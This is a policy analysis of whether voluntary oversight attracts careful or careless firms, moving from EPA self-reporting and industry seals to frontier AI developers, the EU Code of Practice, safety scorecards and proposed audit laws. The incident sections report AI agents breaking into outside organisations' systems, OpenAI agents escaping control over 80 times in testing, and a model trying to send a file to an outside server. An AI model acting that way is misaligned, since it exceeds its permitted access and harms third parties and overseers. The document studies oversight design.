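Companies that volunteer by reporting their own violations take a greater risk than those that display a seal. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced or waived fines for companies that find a violation through their own checks, report it promptly, correct it and commit to auditing themselves regularly. Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under this policy between 1997 and 2003.

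EPA staff disagreed about what these disclosures meant. One inspector said she would be less suspicious of a company that came forward. Another said he would be more suspicious, because a facility that makes a mistake in one area is probably making mistakes in others.

Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, tested both readings. They matched 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with non-disclosing facilities in the same industry that had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years. The matched sample contained 19,986 facilities in total. The outcome was the number of one-time releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured tank.

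After disclosure, these releases fell by 20% relative to the matched facilities. Disclosure was associated with about 0.35 fewer releases a year, and the facilities in the analysis had averaged 1.7. Releases fell by 23% at facilities with a clean recent record, which accounted for most of the improvement. They fell by 7% at facilities with a recent violation or enforcement action, which could easily have been chance. The evidence that the two groups differed was borderline, because a gap this large would have appeared about 6% of the time even if they had responded equally.

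Inspectors visited disclosing facilities with clean records 23% less often, but did not detectably reduce their visits to those with poor records. This suggests that disclosure was useful to inspectors when they combined it with what they already knew about a facility.

These results are evidence of a treatment effect but only weak evidence about selection. Toffel and Short chose non-disclosing facilities with the same records as the disclosing ones, which removed much of the difference that a test of selection would measure. Even the treatment effect is uncertain, because a new manager who took safety seriously might both report old violations and prevent new accidents. Earlier research also found that facilities were more likely to disclose after receiving more attention from regulators, so some of these volunteers were probably responding to pressure.

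The published version of the study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), concludes more broadly that companies which disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved both their legal compliance and environmental performance.

*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations that companies reported themselves with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The self-reported ones were typically minor and more often concerned paperwork about pollution. This is another reason for caution, because a company could gain credit for candour by admitting a late form while not reporting a leak. The EPA's self-reporting policy may partly explain the pattern, since it excluded violations that had caused serious harm or repeated recent ones.

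There is also evidence of improvement under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that companies can have outside auditors certify. Toffel and Short cite research by Potoski and Prakash among studies finding that monitored and certified programmes can improve companies' compliance or performance. But most of the studies they review found little connection between self-regulation and measurable improvement. They also cite a 2008 review of voluntary environmental programmes that found participants improved no more than non-participants. These findings all concern the effects of participating, so they don't show whether better or worse performers are more likely to join.

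### How far strictness explains who joins

| Programme | Strictness of entry | Checking after entry | Sanction | Direction of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | Low: mainly self-assessment | Mainly users' complaints | Removal, rarely used | Adverse |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Low: membership of the trade association | Self-assessment | Expulsion, never used | Adverse |
| EPA self-reporting policy | Moderate: report and correct a violation, with some offences excluded | Self-audits and ordinary inspections | Ordinary legal penalties | Unknown; improvement mainly at facilities with clean records |
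| ISO 14001 | Higher: outside certification | Outside audits | Loss of certificate | Unknown; some studies found improvement |
| BBBOnline privacy seal | High: detailed review and complaints record | Dispute resolution process | Unclear | Not adverse; possibly advantageous |

The two programmes with clear adverse selection largely let companies assess themselves and almost never removed any, which supports the prediction about lax schemes. The prediction that rigorous schemes attract careful companies has much weaker support, because BBBOnline's result depends on three untrustworthy sites and the other two programmes don't test it directly.

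TRUSTe and Responsible Care were lenient at every stage, so we cannot tell whether stricter entry, better checking or a credible threat of expulsion would have done most to change who joined. The programmes also covered different industries and used different measures of good conduct. Causation may run the other way, with poor performers keeping the rules weak. Chemical company executives made up the board of the association that ran Responsible Care, and members with bad records had little reason to want inspections.

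Researchers can make these comparisons only where someone has measured the non-volunteers. King and Lenox point out that the chemical industry was one of the most closely measured in the United States, and that joining a programme helps a company hide poor conduct only while outsiders find that conduct hard to judge. If dirtier companies were more likely to join a lax programme even there, the problem could be worse in an industry with no compulsory reporting.

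Toffel and Short propose checking companies' records before letting them volunteer. The EPA's Performance Track and another federal agency's workplace safety programme already admitted only companies with good records. This makes membership a more reliable sign of quality, but it excludes the companies that most need examination. It also depends on past inspections, because a company that nobody has inspected can have a clean record despite violations.

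## Testing for adverse selection among AI developers

King and Lenox could compare thousands of American chemical plants, which had to report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners had joined Responsible Care. There are only about ten frontier AI developers, and until recently no law made all of them report the same facts about safety. In a group that small, reclassifying one company can change the result. Anyone testing whether the less trustworthy developers volunteer should therefore settle the design before looking at how the developers behaved.

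### A procedure for the test

1. Fix the pool. List every developer that could have accepted the oversight on similar terms, whether or not it did.
2. Date each decision. Record when each developer accepted or declined, and which parts it left out.
3. Choose an outcome that somebody measures in the same way for joiners and refusers.
4. Compare the two groups' conduct before the decisions. Oversight had not yet begun, so a gap at this stage is selection.
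5. Only then compare how much each group changed afterwards.

Suppose volunteers averaged seven serious failures a year before they joined and four afterwards, while refusers went from six to five over the same period. Volunteers had one more failure a year than refusers at the start, so selection was adverse. Their failures then fell by three a year, while those of refusers fell by one. If volunteers would otherwise have improved only as much as refusers did, oversight prevented about two failures a year at each volunteer.

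The baseline should end before the developers learn of the scheme. A developer that expects an audit may tidy up first, and a baseline taken then would make it look more careful than it usually is.

### When there is no record from before joining

Economists who study insurance often have no record of how customers behaved before they bought cover. Pierre-André Chiappori and Bernard Salanié set out a test for this situation in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets* (2000). It uses what the insurer knows about each customer, such as age and type of car, to predict how much cover they will buy and whether they will have an accident. It then checks whether people who bought more cover than predicted also had more accidents than predicted. If they did, the cause could be adverse selection, moral hazard or both. Chiappori and Salanié found no such correlation among young French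 drivers.

An AI version of the adverse selection test would use a developer's size, country and products to predict whether it volunteers for oversight and how many serious incidents it has. It would then check whether the errors in the two predictions are correlated. This wouldn't work with ten developers, because two or three characteristics are enough to make each one unique.

Even with more developers to compare, a correlation between volunteering for oversight and recorded failures would be hard to interpret. Evaluators uncover failures that nobody would otherwise have known about, so developers that volunteer can have more failures on record without failing more often.

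### Randomised offers and a switch to compulsory audits

Randomising offers provides the missing baseline. Suppose an evaluator offers to examine a randomly chosen half of a large group of developers, and half of those accept. The developers that accept then average four serious failures a year and those that decline average six, so all those offered an examination average five. Developers that received no offer average 6.5.

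Because a lottery decided who got an offer, the two groups should have been alike beforehand. The offers therefore prevented an average of 1.5 failures per developer. Only half of the developers accepted, so examination must have prevented an average of three failures at each developer that accepted. Without examination, those developers would have averaged seven failures, compared with six at the developers that declined, so selection was adverse. Nobody could observe the average of seven directly, but the lottery makes it possible to estimate it. The estimate is valid only if receiving an offer does not change the conduct of developers that decline it, and if failures are counted equally well at every developer.

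A later switch to compulsory audits can also separate selection from treatment. Suppose failures per refuser fall from six to three once evaluators examine everyone, while failures per original volunteer stay at four. The audits then appear to have prevented three failures at each refuser, and the volunteers' one extra failure is due to selection. This assumes that audits work equally well on both groups. It also assumes that nothing else changed, which is doubtful because new laws often follow scandals that change companies' behaviour anyway. Illinois will require developers to undergo audits, which may eventually provide such a switch.

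### How little eight developers can show

If four of eight developers volunteered for oversight, and three of the volunteers but one of the others had a serious incident, the volunteers would look three times as dangerous as the non-volunteers.

If volunteering had nothing to do with incidents, each of the 70 possible groups of four developers from the eight would be equally likely to be the four that had an incident. Exactly three of the four are volunteers in 16 of these groups (four ways to choose the three volunteers, times four ways to choose the other developer), and all four are volunteers in one. The probability of a result at least this bad for the volunteers would therefore be 17/70, or about 0.24.

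This calculation is a one-sided exact test, which counts only results in which volunteers do worse. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the probability is below 0.05. With four volunteers and four others, the result reaches that threshold only if every volunteer has an incident and none of the others do, which has a probability of 1/70, or 0.014.

The test would therefore miss most real differences. If each volunteer had a 75% chance of a serious incident and each refuser a 25% chance, the test would detect this large difference only about 10% of the time, because that is how often complete separation would occur. A result of "no significant difference" among eight developers is almost no evidence that volunteers and refusers are alike.

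More developers would help. If three quarters of the incidents still occurred at developers that had volunteered, the probability would be 0.07 with 16 developers and 0.02 with 24, but there are far fewer than 24 frontier developers.

The exact test also assumes that incidents at different developers are independent. Irregular's mistakes, which ITPro linked to incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, break this assumption. Three incidents with a shared cause are weaker evidence about the developers than three with separate causes.

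### Who signed the EU Code of Practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives the clearest public division between developers that volunteered and those that did not. The Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that do not sign must still obey the law and prove their compliance in another way.

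The Commission announced 26 early signatories on 1 August 2025 (Kroet, 2025). In September 2026 its list had 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai were not on the list. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) still named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral as signatories in October. The Commission's list gives no dates, so outsiders cannot tell from it when each company joined or whether any have left.

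Signing the Code is a much smaller step than admitting an evaluator, but the Code is still useful for a test because any provider could sign it on the same terms by sending in a form. This makes the pool of potential participants easier to identify than it is for embedded evaluators, where outsiders don't know which developers received an offer.

In *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) compared signatories directly with other companies. They scored the public documentation of 39 AI models on 21 questions based on the AI Act. Models from signatories averaged 27.6 points out of 42, and models from other companies averaged 26.3.

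The 39 models behind that small gap came from only 13 providers, and four signatories (Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI) supplied 18 of the models. A company tends to document all its models in a similar way, so the comparison is closer to one between four companies and nine than one between 18 models and 21. The signatories were better at describing what their models are for (63% against 47%), but worse on training data (45% against 51%) and on computing and energy (6% against 17%). Dalerci and colleagues think this is because the signatories mostly sell access to their models and need rules for customers, while many of the others publish models for anyone to download and have to describe how they are built.

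Some models in the sample also predate the Code, such as Gemma 2, which Google released in 2024, while others came out after their developers had signed. Scoring the older models separately would give a rough baseline. As it stands, the comparison is not good evidence of selection in either direction.

An earlier set of promises does not allow a comparison with companies that refused. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that made safety commitments to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

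Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher, and Apple was the last to sign. TRUSTe's first members also seem to have been its most trustworthy. But the order of signing may reflect whom the White House approached first. The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI companies, which had more AI safety work to report than a company like Apple. The scores also depend on what companies chose to publish. Eleven of the 16 scored zero for protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and some of them may have had good reason not to disclose their security measures.

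### What the safety scorecards add

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers both signatories and companies that refused to sign. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including risk assessments, safety frameworks and governance. The scores run from 0 to 4.3.

| Developer | EU Code | Score, July 2026 | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 |
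|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Signed | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Signed, as Google | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | Not signed | 1.32 | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | Not signed | 0.88 | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | 0.87 | D− | D− |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral | Signed | 0.33 | Not graded | F |

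The full signatories averaged 1.82 and the other companies 0.84, which looks like advantageous selection. But how surprising this gap is depends on choices that a researcher could easily make after seeing the scores. Each probability below is the chance that the signatories would score at least this well if signing were unrelated to safety.

| Choice | Probability |
|---|---|
| All nine companies, compared by rank | 18/126 = 0.14 |
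| All nine, compared by average score | 6/126 = 0.05 |
| All nine by rank, counting xAI as a signatory | 35/126 = 0.28 |
| By rank, leaving out Mistral | 1/56 = 0.02 |
| By rank, leaving out the Chinese companies | 4/15 = 0.27 |

Mistral could be left out because it is arguably not at the frontier, and xAI could be counted as a signatory because it signed the chapter most relevant to safety. Leaving out Mistral would strengthen the case that careful companies volunteer, while counting xAI would weaken it. Deciding in advance which companies to include and how to treat partial signatures prevents researchers from making these choices to fit the conclusion they want.

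These scores also date from almost a year after the first signatures, so they could reflect the effects of signing. The July 2025 edition is a better baseline because it came out before the Commission's first list of signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already the top three of the seven companies in that edition. They therefore led before the Code could have affected them, which is the best evidence that selection was advantageous among the largest developers. But the 2025 edition did not include Mistral, the signatory that came last when the institute first graded it.

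There is less evidence that signing changed anything. Of the three full signatories graded in both December 2025 and July 2026, two kept the same grade and OpenAI's fell. xAI fell to an F despite having signed the safety chapter. Meta, which had refused to sign, was the only company whose grade rose. The comparison starts four months after most companies had signed, so it would miss any early improvement. It also covers a period when all the companies were preparing for compulsory rules. The Future of Life Institute notes that Meta was among five developers that published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

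A further problem affects the index's most striking pattern. The institute invited each company to complete a survey about its safety practices, but Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not respond, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. These companies hold the bottom four places. If responding were unrelated to safety, the four non-responders would all rank last by chance once in 126 cases.

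Completing the survey is a small act of volunteering, but the reviewers used the answers when they gave their grades, which weakens this as evidence that safer developers are the ones that volunteer. A company that did not answer gave the reviewers less to credit, however careful it was, so the index did not measure companies that answered and those that did not in the same way. Comparisons over time have the same problem. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies completed the survey for the first time for the December 2025 edition, so any rise in their scores in that edition may have come partly from answering it.

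The reviewers also knew which company they were grading and set their own weights, so they could have rewarded a company for signing the Code or for having a good reputation. Mistral says the index does not suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify. That may partly explain why it came last, although the reviewers also criticised its weak results on safety benchmarks and its lack of a published safety framework.

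The record on pause pledges does not favour the companies that signed the Code. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if they approached certain dangers. Three of the four signed the Code and one refused. A company that never made such a pledge could not weaken or drop one, so broken pledges are a poor measure for comparing volunteers with other companies.

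### Why examined developers have more incidents on record

The index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the public learned that several developers' AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. In July, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026, *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*). Meta later disclosed an incident as well.

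Of the three companies with incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code and Meta did not. If the other three American and European companies in the index had no incidents, two of the four full signatories had one and so did one of the two other companies, which is the same rate. Google may also have had an incident. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson as saying that every major AI laboratory had identified the problem, although the only other companies it names are Anthropic and Meta. Adding Google would make it three signatories out of four, but the exact probability of a result at least that bad for signatories by chance would still be 0.6. If the spokesperson is right about every laboratory, counting which developers have had an incident cannot distinguish volunteers from refusers, because they all have.

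Counting incidents at each developer would be more informative if the counts were comparable. They are not, because the public record depends on more than what happened:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose two developers each have ten incidents involving their AI agents. The first has outside evaluators, detects eight of the incidents and publishes all eight. The second has no outside evaluators, detects four and publishes two. The published counts make the first developer appear four times as dangerous as the second, although their agents behaved equally badly.

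The July disclosures suggest that detection varies widely. Anthropic had not noticed its incidents when they happened and went looking only after OpenAI's announcement. Freedman and Hadfield want the government to license private evaluators, and Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation with the same aim. They argue that if either company had kept quiet, no independent institution would have discovered the incidents. That claim is too strong for the attack on Hugging Face, whose own security team noticed suspicious activity, but it is more convincing for the incidents that Anthropic found in old records.

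California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how incomplete the public record can be. According to the state, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS reports that this is more than the company had publicly disclosed or outside researchers had found. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that none of the allegations has been tested in court, and the attorney general's office says that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents. It is also unclear how serious most of the incidents were, because the office has called them both losses of control and "cyber incidents", and an agent can escape its instructions without attacking anyone.

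OpenAI's 80 is not comparable with the handful known at Anthropic or Meta, because California got its figure through a legal investigation, whereas the other companies' figures come from what they chose to announce. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* says that the attorney general was also examining Anthropic in September. If he obtains a count from Anthropic using the same definition, the two companies' counts will be easier to compare.

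A developer can also change its count of reported incidents without changing its conduct. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents, under which it would lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. OpenAI will now probably report some incidents it would previously have withheld, so its count should rise between early 2026 and 2027 even if its agents behave better. Developers that run more agents should also have more incidents, so a fair comparison needs a rate, such as incidents per million hours of agent activity.

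Outsiders can sometimes find problems at developers that have not volunteered for oversight. The Vanguard USA reports that Cohere said one of Alibaba's models tried to send a file to an outside server during a test. This is a single report from a competitor, but it is a reason not to treat Alibaba's short public record as clean.

### Developers that join after a bad year

Suppose a developer averages five serious incidents a year and then, mostly through bad luck, has nine. Embarrassed, it admits an evaluator, and the next year it has five again. The evaluator seems to have prevented four incidents but may have prevented none. The bad year also distorts the test for selection, because a researcher who uses it as the baseline will conclude that the developer was much more careless than one that refused evaluation and also averages five incidents a year.

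Economists call a related pattern Ashenfelter's dip, after Orley Ashenfelter, who noticed in the 1970s that people's earnings tended to fall just before they enrolled in job training. Some of those people's earnings would have recovered without any training.

Both developers with embedded evaluators brought them in after a series of incidents. Anthropic gave METR employee-level access about three months after disclosing its incidents. OpenAI announced its four assessors in the same week that California sued it over its incidents. If OpenAI has fewer incidents in 2027, the assessors may be part of the reason, but so may OpenAI's earlier decisions to restrict access to the model involved in the Hugging Face attack and strengthen safeguards across its research systems.

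A longer baseline reduces this problem because one unusual year matters less in an average of four or five, but frontier developers have not been running powerful agents for that long. The alternative is to compare each joiner with a refuser that had a similarly bad period. Meta could serve as a comparison if it does not admit embedded evaluators, but it is only one company.

### Which readings survive

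The evidence contradicts the simplest form of adverse selection, in which careless developers sign up and careful ones stay away. The three developers that outside experts rated highest before the Code came into force all signed it. The index depends heavily on what companies say about themselves, so these three could be less trustworthy than they look, but no group of more careful developers stayed out.

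Advantageous selection among the biggest developers is possible, but their resources and customers may explain both their scores and their signatures. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can afford large safety and legal teams. They also have European business customers who may want reassurance, whereas DeepSeek might gain much less from signing. A company could sign and employ a large safety team for these reasons without being any more honest than its rivals.

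Weakly rated developers, such as Mistral and xAI, volunteer too. The volunteering formula predicts this for a scheme that demands little of its members and rarely exposes them. The Code was close to such a scheme in its first year because the Commission could not issue fines until August 2026. Mistral, a European company, may also have valued good relations with European regulators more than its rivals did. The Code therefore seems to have attracted companies from both ends of the index, and a signature alone is weak evidence of a developer's quality.

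For embedded evaluators, the evidence is mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest scores in the index, which suggests advantageous selection, but they also have some of the most serious incidents on record, which suggests adverse selection. Disclosure raises a developer's score but also adds to its incident record, so a candid developer would do well on the first measure and badly on the second even if its conduct were average. The incidents do show that a developer can volunteer without having a clean record.

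### What developers and evaluators would have to publish

The EU is now collecting answers from both companies that signed the Code and companies that did not. The AI Office began enforcing the AI Act in August, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), and its powers apply to both groups. In late August the Commission sent questions about safety and security to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48. The Commission has not named the companies, and receiving questions does not imply that a company broke the law.

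If the Commission asked signatories and refusers the same questions, their answers would come closer than any existing data to a common outcome measure for the two groups. Researchers would still have to compare models of a similar age, because the Act gives companies extra time to make older models comply.

The follow-up has been less even. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and how they had changed their practices in response. This makes sense as enforcement, but as research it would repeat the detection problem, because the companies with known incidents would get the most scrutiny and end up with the longest records. Uuk also describes an open letter urging the EU to develop the capacity to verify what companies declare about themselves, such as their computing use and test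 results.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is another potential source of data. It relies on developers to disclose evidence about risks and gives public bodies a role in checking their claims. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say in *Trust but Verify* that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Testing for selection would also require the state to apply one definition of an incident to every developer and publish the totals by company.

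| Who would publish it | What they would publish | What it would make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Every offer of outside oversight, with its date, terms and answer | Identifying refusers |
| Developers | Serious incidents under a shared definition, with the dates they occurred and came to light | Comparing conduct before joining |
| Developers | Hours of agent activity, and the share they monitored | Calculating rates and allowing for detection |
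| Evaluators | Developers they approached, requests that developers refused and hours spent searching | Telling a careful developer from one that nobody examined |
| Evaluators | Examinations that found nothing | Avoiding a record made up only of failures |
| Evaluators | Results of the same outside tests on developers that did not volunteer | Comparing joiners and refusers directly |

Developers would object to publishing some of this, sometimes rightly. A detailed list of incidents could show an attacker which safeguards are weak. Developers could instead give the details to a regulator and publish yearly totals.

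Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, six months after making a commitment, what they did for each part of it and whether this differs from what they would have done anyway. The difference is hard to verify because a company can always claim that it changed its plans. That claim would be more credible if the company had filed its plans with a regulator before signing.

An evaluator already inside a developer could also randomise its own work. A single developer conducts far more training runs and tests than there are developers. The evaluator could randomly choose which ones to search closely, leave the rest to the developer's usual monitoring, and compare how many incidents came to light in each group. If twice as many came to light in the closely searched group, researchers would know roughly how far to discount the longer incident records of examined developers. The developer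 would have to let the evaluator draw from all its runs, which OpenAI has not done for METR.

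## Deciding whether participation is voluntary or compulsory

OpenAI could limit METR to a single training run because no law required the company to offer more. The designer of an oversight scheme can accept this and rely on pledges, reward developers that join, or ask legislators to make participation compulsory. In the volunteering formula, a pledge mainly adds goodwill, a reward raises the gain from an audit, and a legal duty adds a penalty for refusing.

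### Pledges

A developer gains goodwill as soon as it signs a pledge, before any evaluator has looked at its models. Suppose signing earns each of the two invented developers 5, and either can keep its pledge by buying a narrow, unpublished review for 2. Neither risks a public failure, so both gain 3, and an observer can't tell from their signatures which one is careful. The White House Accord is close to this case because it leaves almost every term to its signatories. The developers that don't sign are those with no use for the goodwill of whoever is asking, such as a company that sells mainly in another country.

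A pledge demands more of a developer when it is specific enough for others to tell whether it has been broken. For example, critics could compare OpenAI's terms with Altman's promise of "employee-like access". But developers that foresee such comparisons may prefer to sign something vaguer.

### Rewards for joining

If buyers do not yet recognise a rigorous audit, the careful developer loses 4 by joining and the careless one loses 27. Organisers can solve this problem with a reward that attracts only the careful developer. If they pay every developer that joins, the reward must be between 4 and 27. If they pay only developers that pass, it can be anywhere between 4.2 and 90, because the careful developer has a 95% chance of passing (4 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 4.2) and the careless one has a 30% chance (27 ÷ 0.30 = 90). Organisers who cannot calculate the right reward precisely should therefore pay only developers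 that pass.

This assumes that the reward is worth the same to both developers, which is unlikely for protection from lawsuits because a careless developer expects to be sued more often. If protection were worth 5 to the careful developer and 100 to the careless one, both would join, but the careless developer would gain 3 on average and the careful one only 0.75. Protection also creates moral hazard, because the developer no longer pays for all the harm it causes. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given certified developers some protection in injury lawsuits.

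The two main American proposals for compulsory audits do not offer developers this bargain. Illinois has enacted one of them, SB 315. The version that the state senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, does not relieve anyone of duties under other laws. The other, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is a federal bill that would protect evaluators instead. It would license private evaluators of AI developers, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), and make them immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

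Immunity from liability affects which evaluators volunteer. Without it, a well-funded evaluator might stay away for fear of ruin, while one with few assets would have little to lose. But immunity also removes a reason to be thorough, so the threat of losing the licence has to provide more of the incentive.

Access to public contracts is a simpler reward, because a contract is worth about as much to a careless developer as to a careful one with similar sales. It has no effect on developers that don't sell to governments. States could use it even if Congress barred them from imposing audits directly, since the FRONTIER Act leaves them free to set rules for their own purchases of AI. But a government that badly wants a particular model may waive the requirement.

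Insurance discounts for audits would attract developers that expect to pay for the harm they cause. An insurer loses money if it gives discounts for worthless audits, so it has a reason to distinguish good audits from bad ones. A developer needs the discount less if it is rich enough to cover its own losses, or so poor that it would go bankrupt before paying for a catastrophe.

### What Illinois and Congress would require

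A legal duty to take part penalizes developers that stay out. If the penalty exceeds the 24 that the careless developer loses from a trusted, rigorous audit, both developers take part. Outsiders can then learn nothing from the fact that a developer was audited and have to look at the audit's result instead.

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says that Illinois requires an independent audit, which the frontier AI laws of California and New York do not. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to check whether it has complied with the law's safety requirements, including its own published framework for managing catastrophic risk. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, but the developer may forbid it to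 copy them or take notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The FRONTIER Act copies most of these terms for its own annual audit. It adds access to staff and systems, which the Illinois text does not mention. It also requires continuing assessment of the very largest developers by a licensed IVO.

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act annual audit | FRONTIER Act assessment by an IVO |
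|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold | Over $500 million in the previous year | Over $50 million in three years | Over $5 billion in three years |
| AI spending threshold | None | $1 billion in three years | $10 billion in three years |
| What the evaluator judges | Compliance with the law and the developer's framework | Compliance with the developer's framework | Whether the developer's precautions are adequate |
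| Frequency of reports | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Who picks the evaluator | The developer | The developer | The developer, from licensed IVOs |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

All three duties apply only to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

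A developer that skipped its audit for a year could face penalties of up to $365 million under the federal bill, while a first violation in Illinois costs at most $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for a company at the threshold. A careless developer might rather pay that than open its records, although openly breaking the law would also damage its reputation.

The standard the evaluator applies matters even more. An audit against the developer's own framework rewards developers that promise little, because vague promises are hard to break. Illinois lists the subjects a framework must cover but mostly lets the developer decide how to address them. The FRONTIER Act would have a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, set minimum requirements. Only the IVO would judge whether the precautions were good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic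 risk. That test is loose, since optimistic assumptions about the benefits could justify a lot of risk.

Congress has already narrowed the proposal once. According to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, a June draft required "large" developers to hire an IVO, whereas the July bill requires this only of "very large" ones. The duty begins only a year after the government licenses an IVO that has capacity for a client. If no suitable evaluator applies for a license, even the largest developers will not have to hire one.

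### How federal law could displace the Illinois audit

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for third-party auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, names SB 315 among the laws this clause is aimed at.

Such a clause could leave some developers with no required audit. If the bill had become law on 1 July 2027, it would have blocked the Illinois audits due from January 2028, but developers would not have had to hire a federal auditor until July 2028. Some companies would also have been permanently exempt from audits because the two laws use different thresholds. Developers can avoid two audits without pre-emption, since the Illinois law already allows them to comply through a federal law with equivalent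 requirements.

The bill has made little progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. The Democrats then won the House in November's elections.

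On 19 November Trahan, the bill's Democratic sponsor, released an outline that would make federal law a minimum and leave more protective state laws in force. Ten days later she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him. Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

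A floor would require someone to decide whether Illinois's audit is more protective than the federal one, and the answer is not obvious. Illinois covers some companies that the federal bill misses, but the federal bill has larger fines and gives auditors more access. Illinois also faces a risk from the executive branch. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

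### The duty in the EU Code

Signing the EU Code of Practice is voluntary, but a company that signs the safety and security chapter agrees to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate its most capable models, in addition to running its own tests.

A signatory can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as another model whose risks have already been found acceptable. The second is when the signatory searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, but failed to appoint one. It must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

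Both exceptions are reasonable, since repeating an evaluation may be wasteful and qualified evaluators are scarce. But both could favour the wrong developers. An overconfident developer is more likely to believe its new model is as safe as an old one. A developer that does not want an evaluator could offer terms that no good evaluator would accept, and then report that it could not find one. The AI Office should therefore ask to see the terms the developer offered as well as evidence of the search.

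Refusing to sign, as Meta did, avoids this duty but not the AI Office's own power to evaluate a model.

### Who stays outside a compulsory scheme

Thresholds exempt small companies from audits, but size is an imperfect measure of danger. The five invented developers below have each trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

| Developer | Revenue, last year | Revenue, three years | AI spending, three years | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act audit | IVO |
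|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant | $20 billion | $40 billion | $30 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mid-sized company | $600 million | $1 billion | $4 billion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Frugal company | $600 million | $1 billion | $800 million | Yes | No | No |
| Newcomer | $100 million | $150 million | $2 billion | No | Yes | No |
| Laboratory with no products | $0 | $0 | $5 billion | No | No | No |

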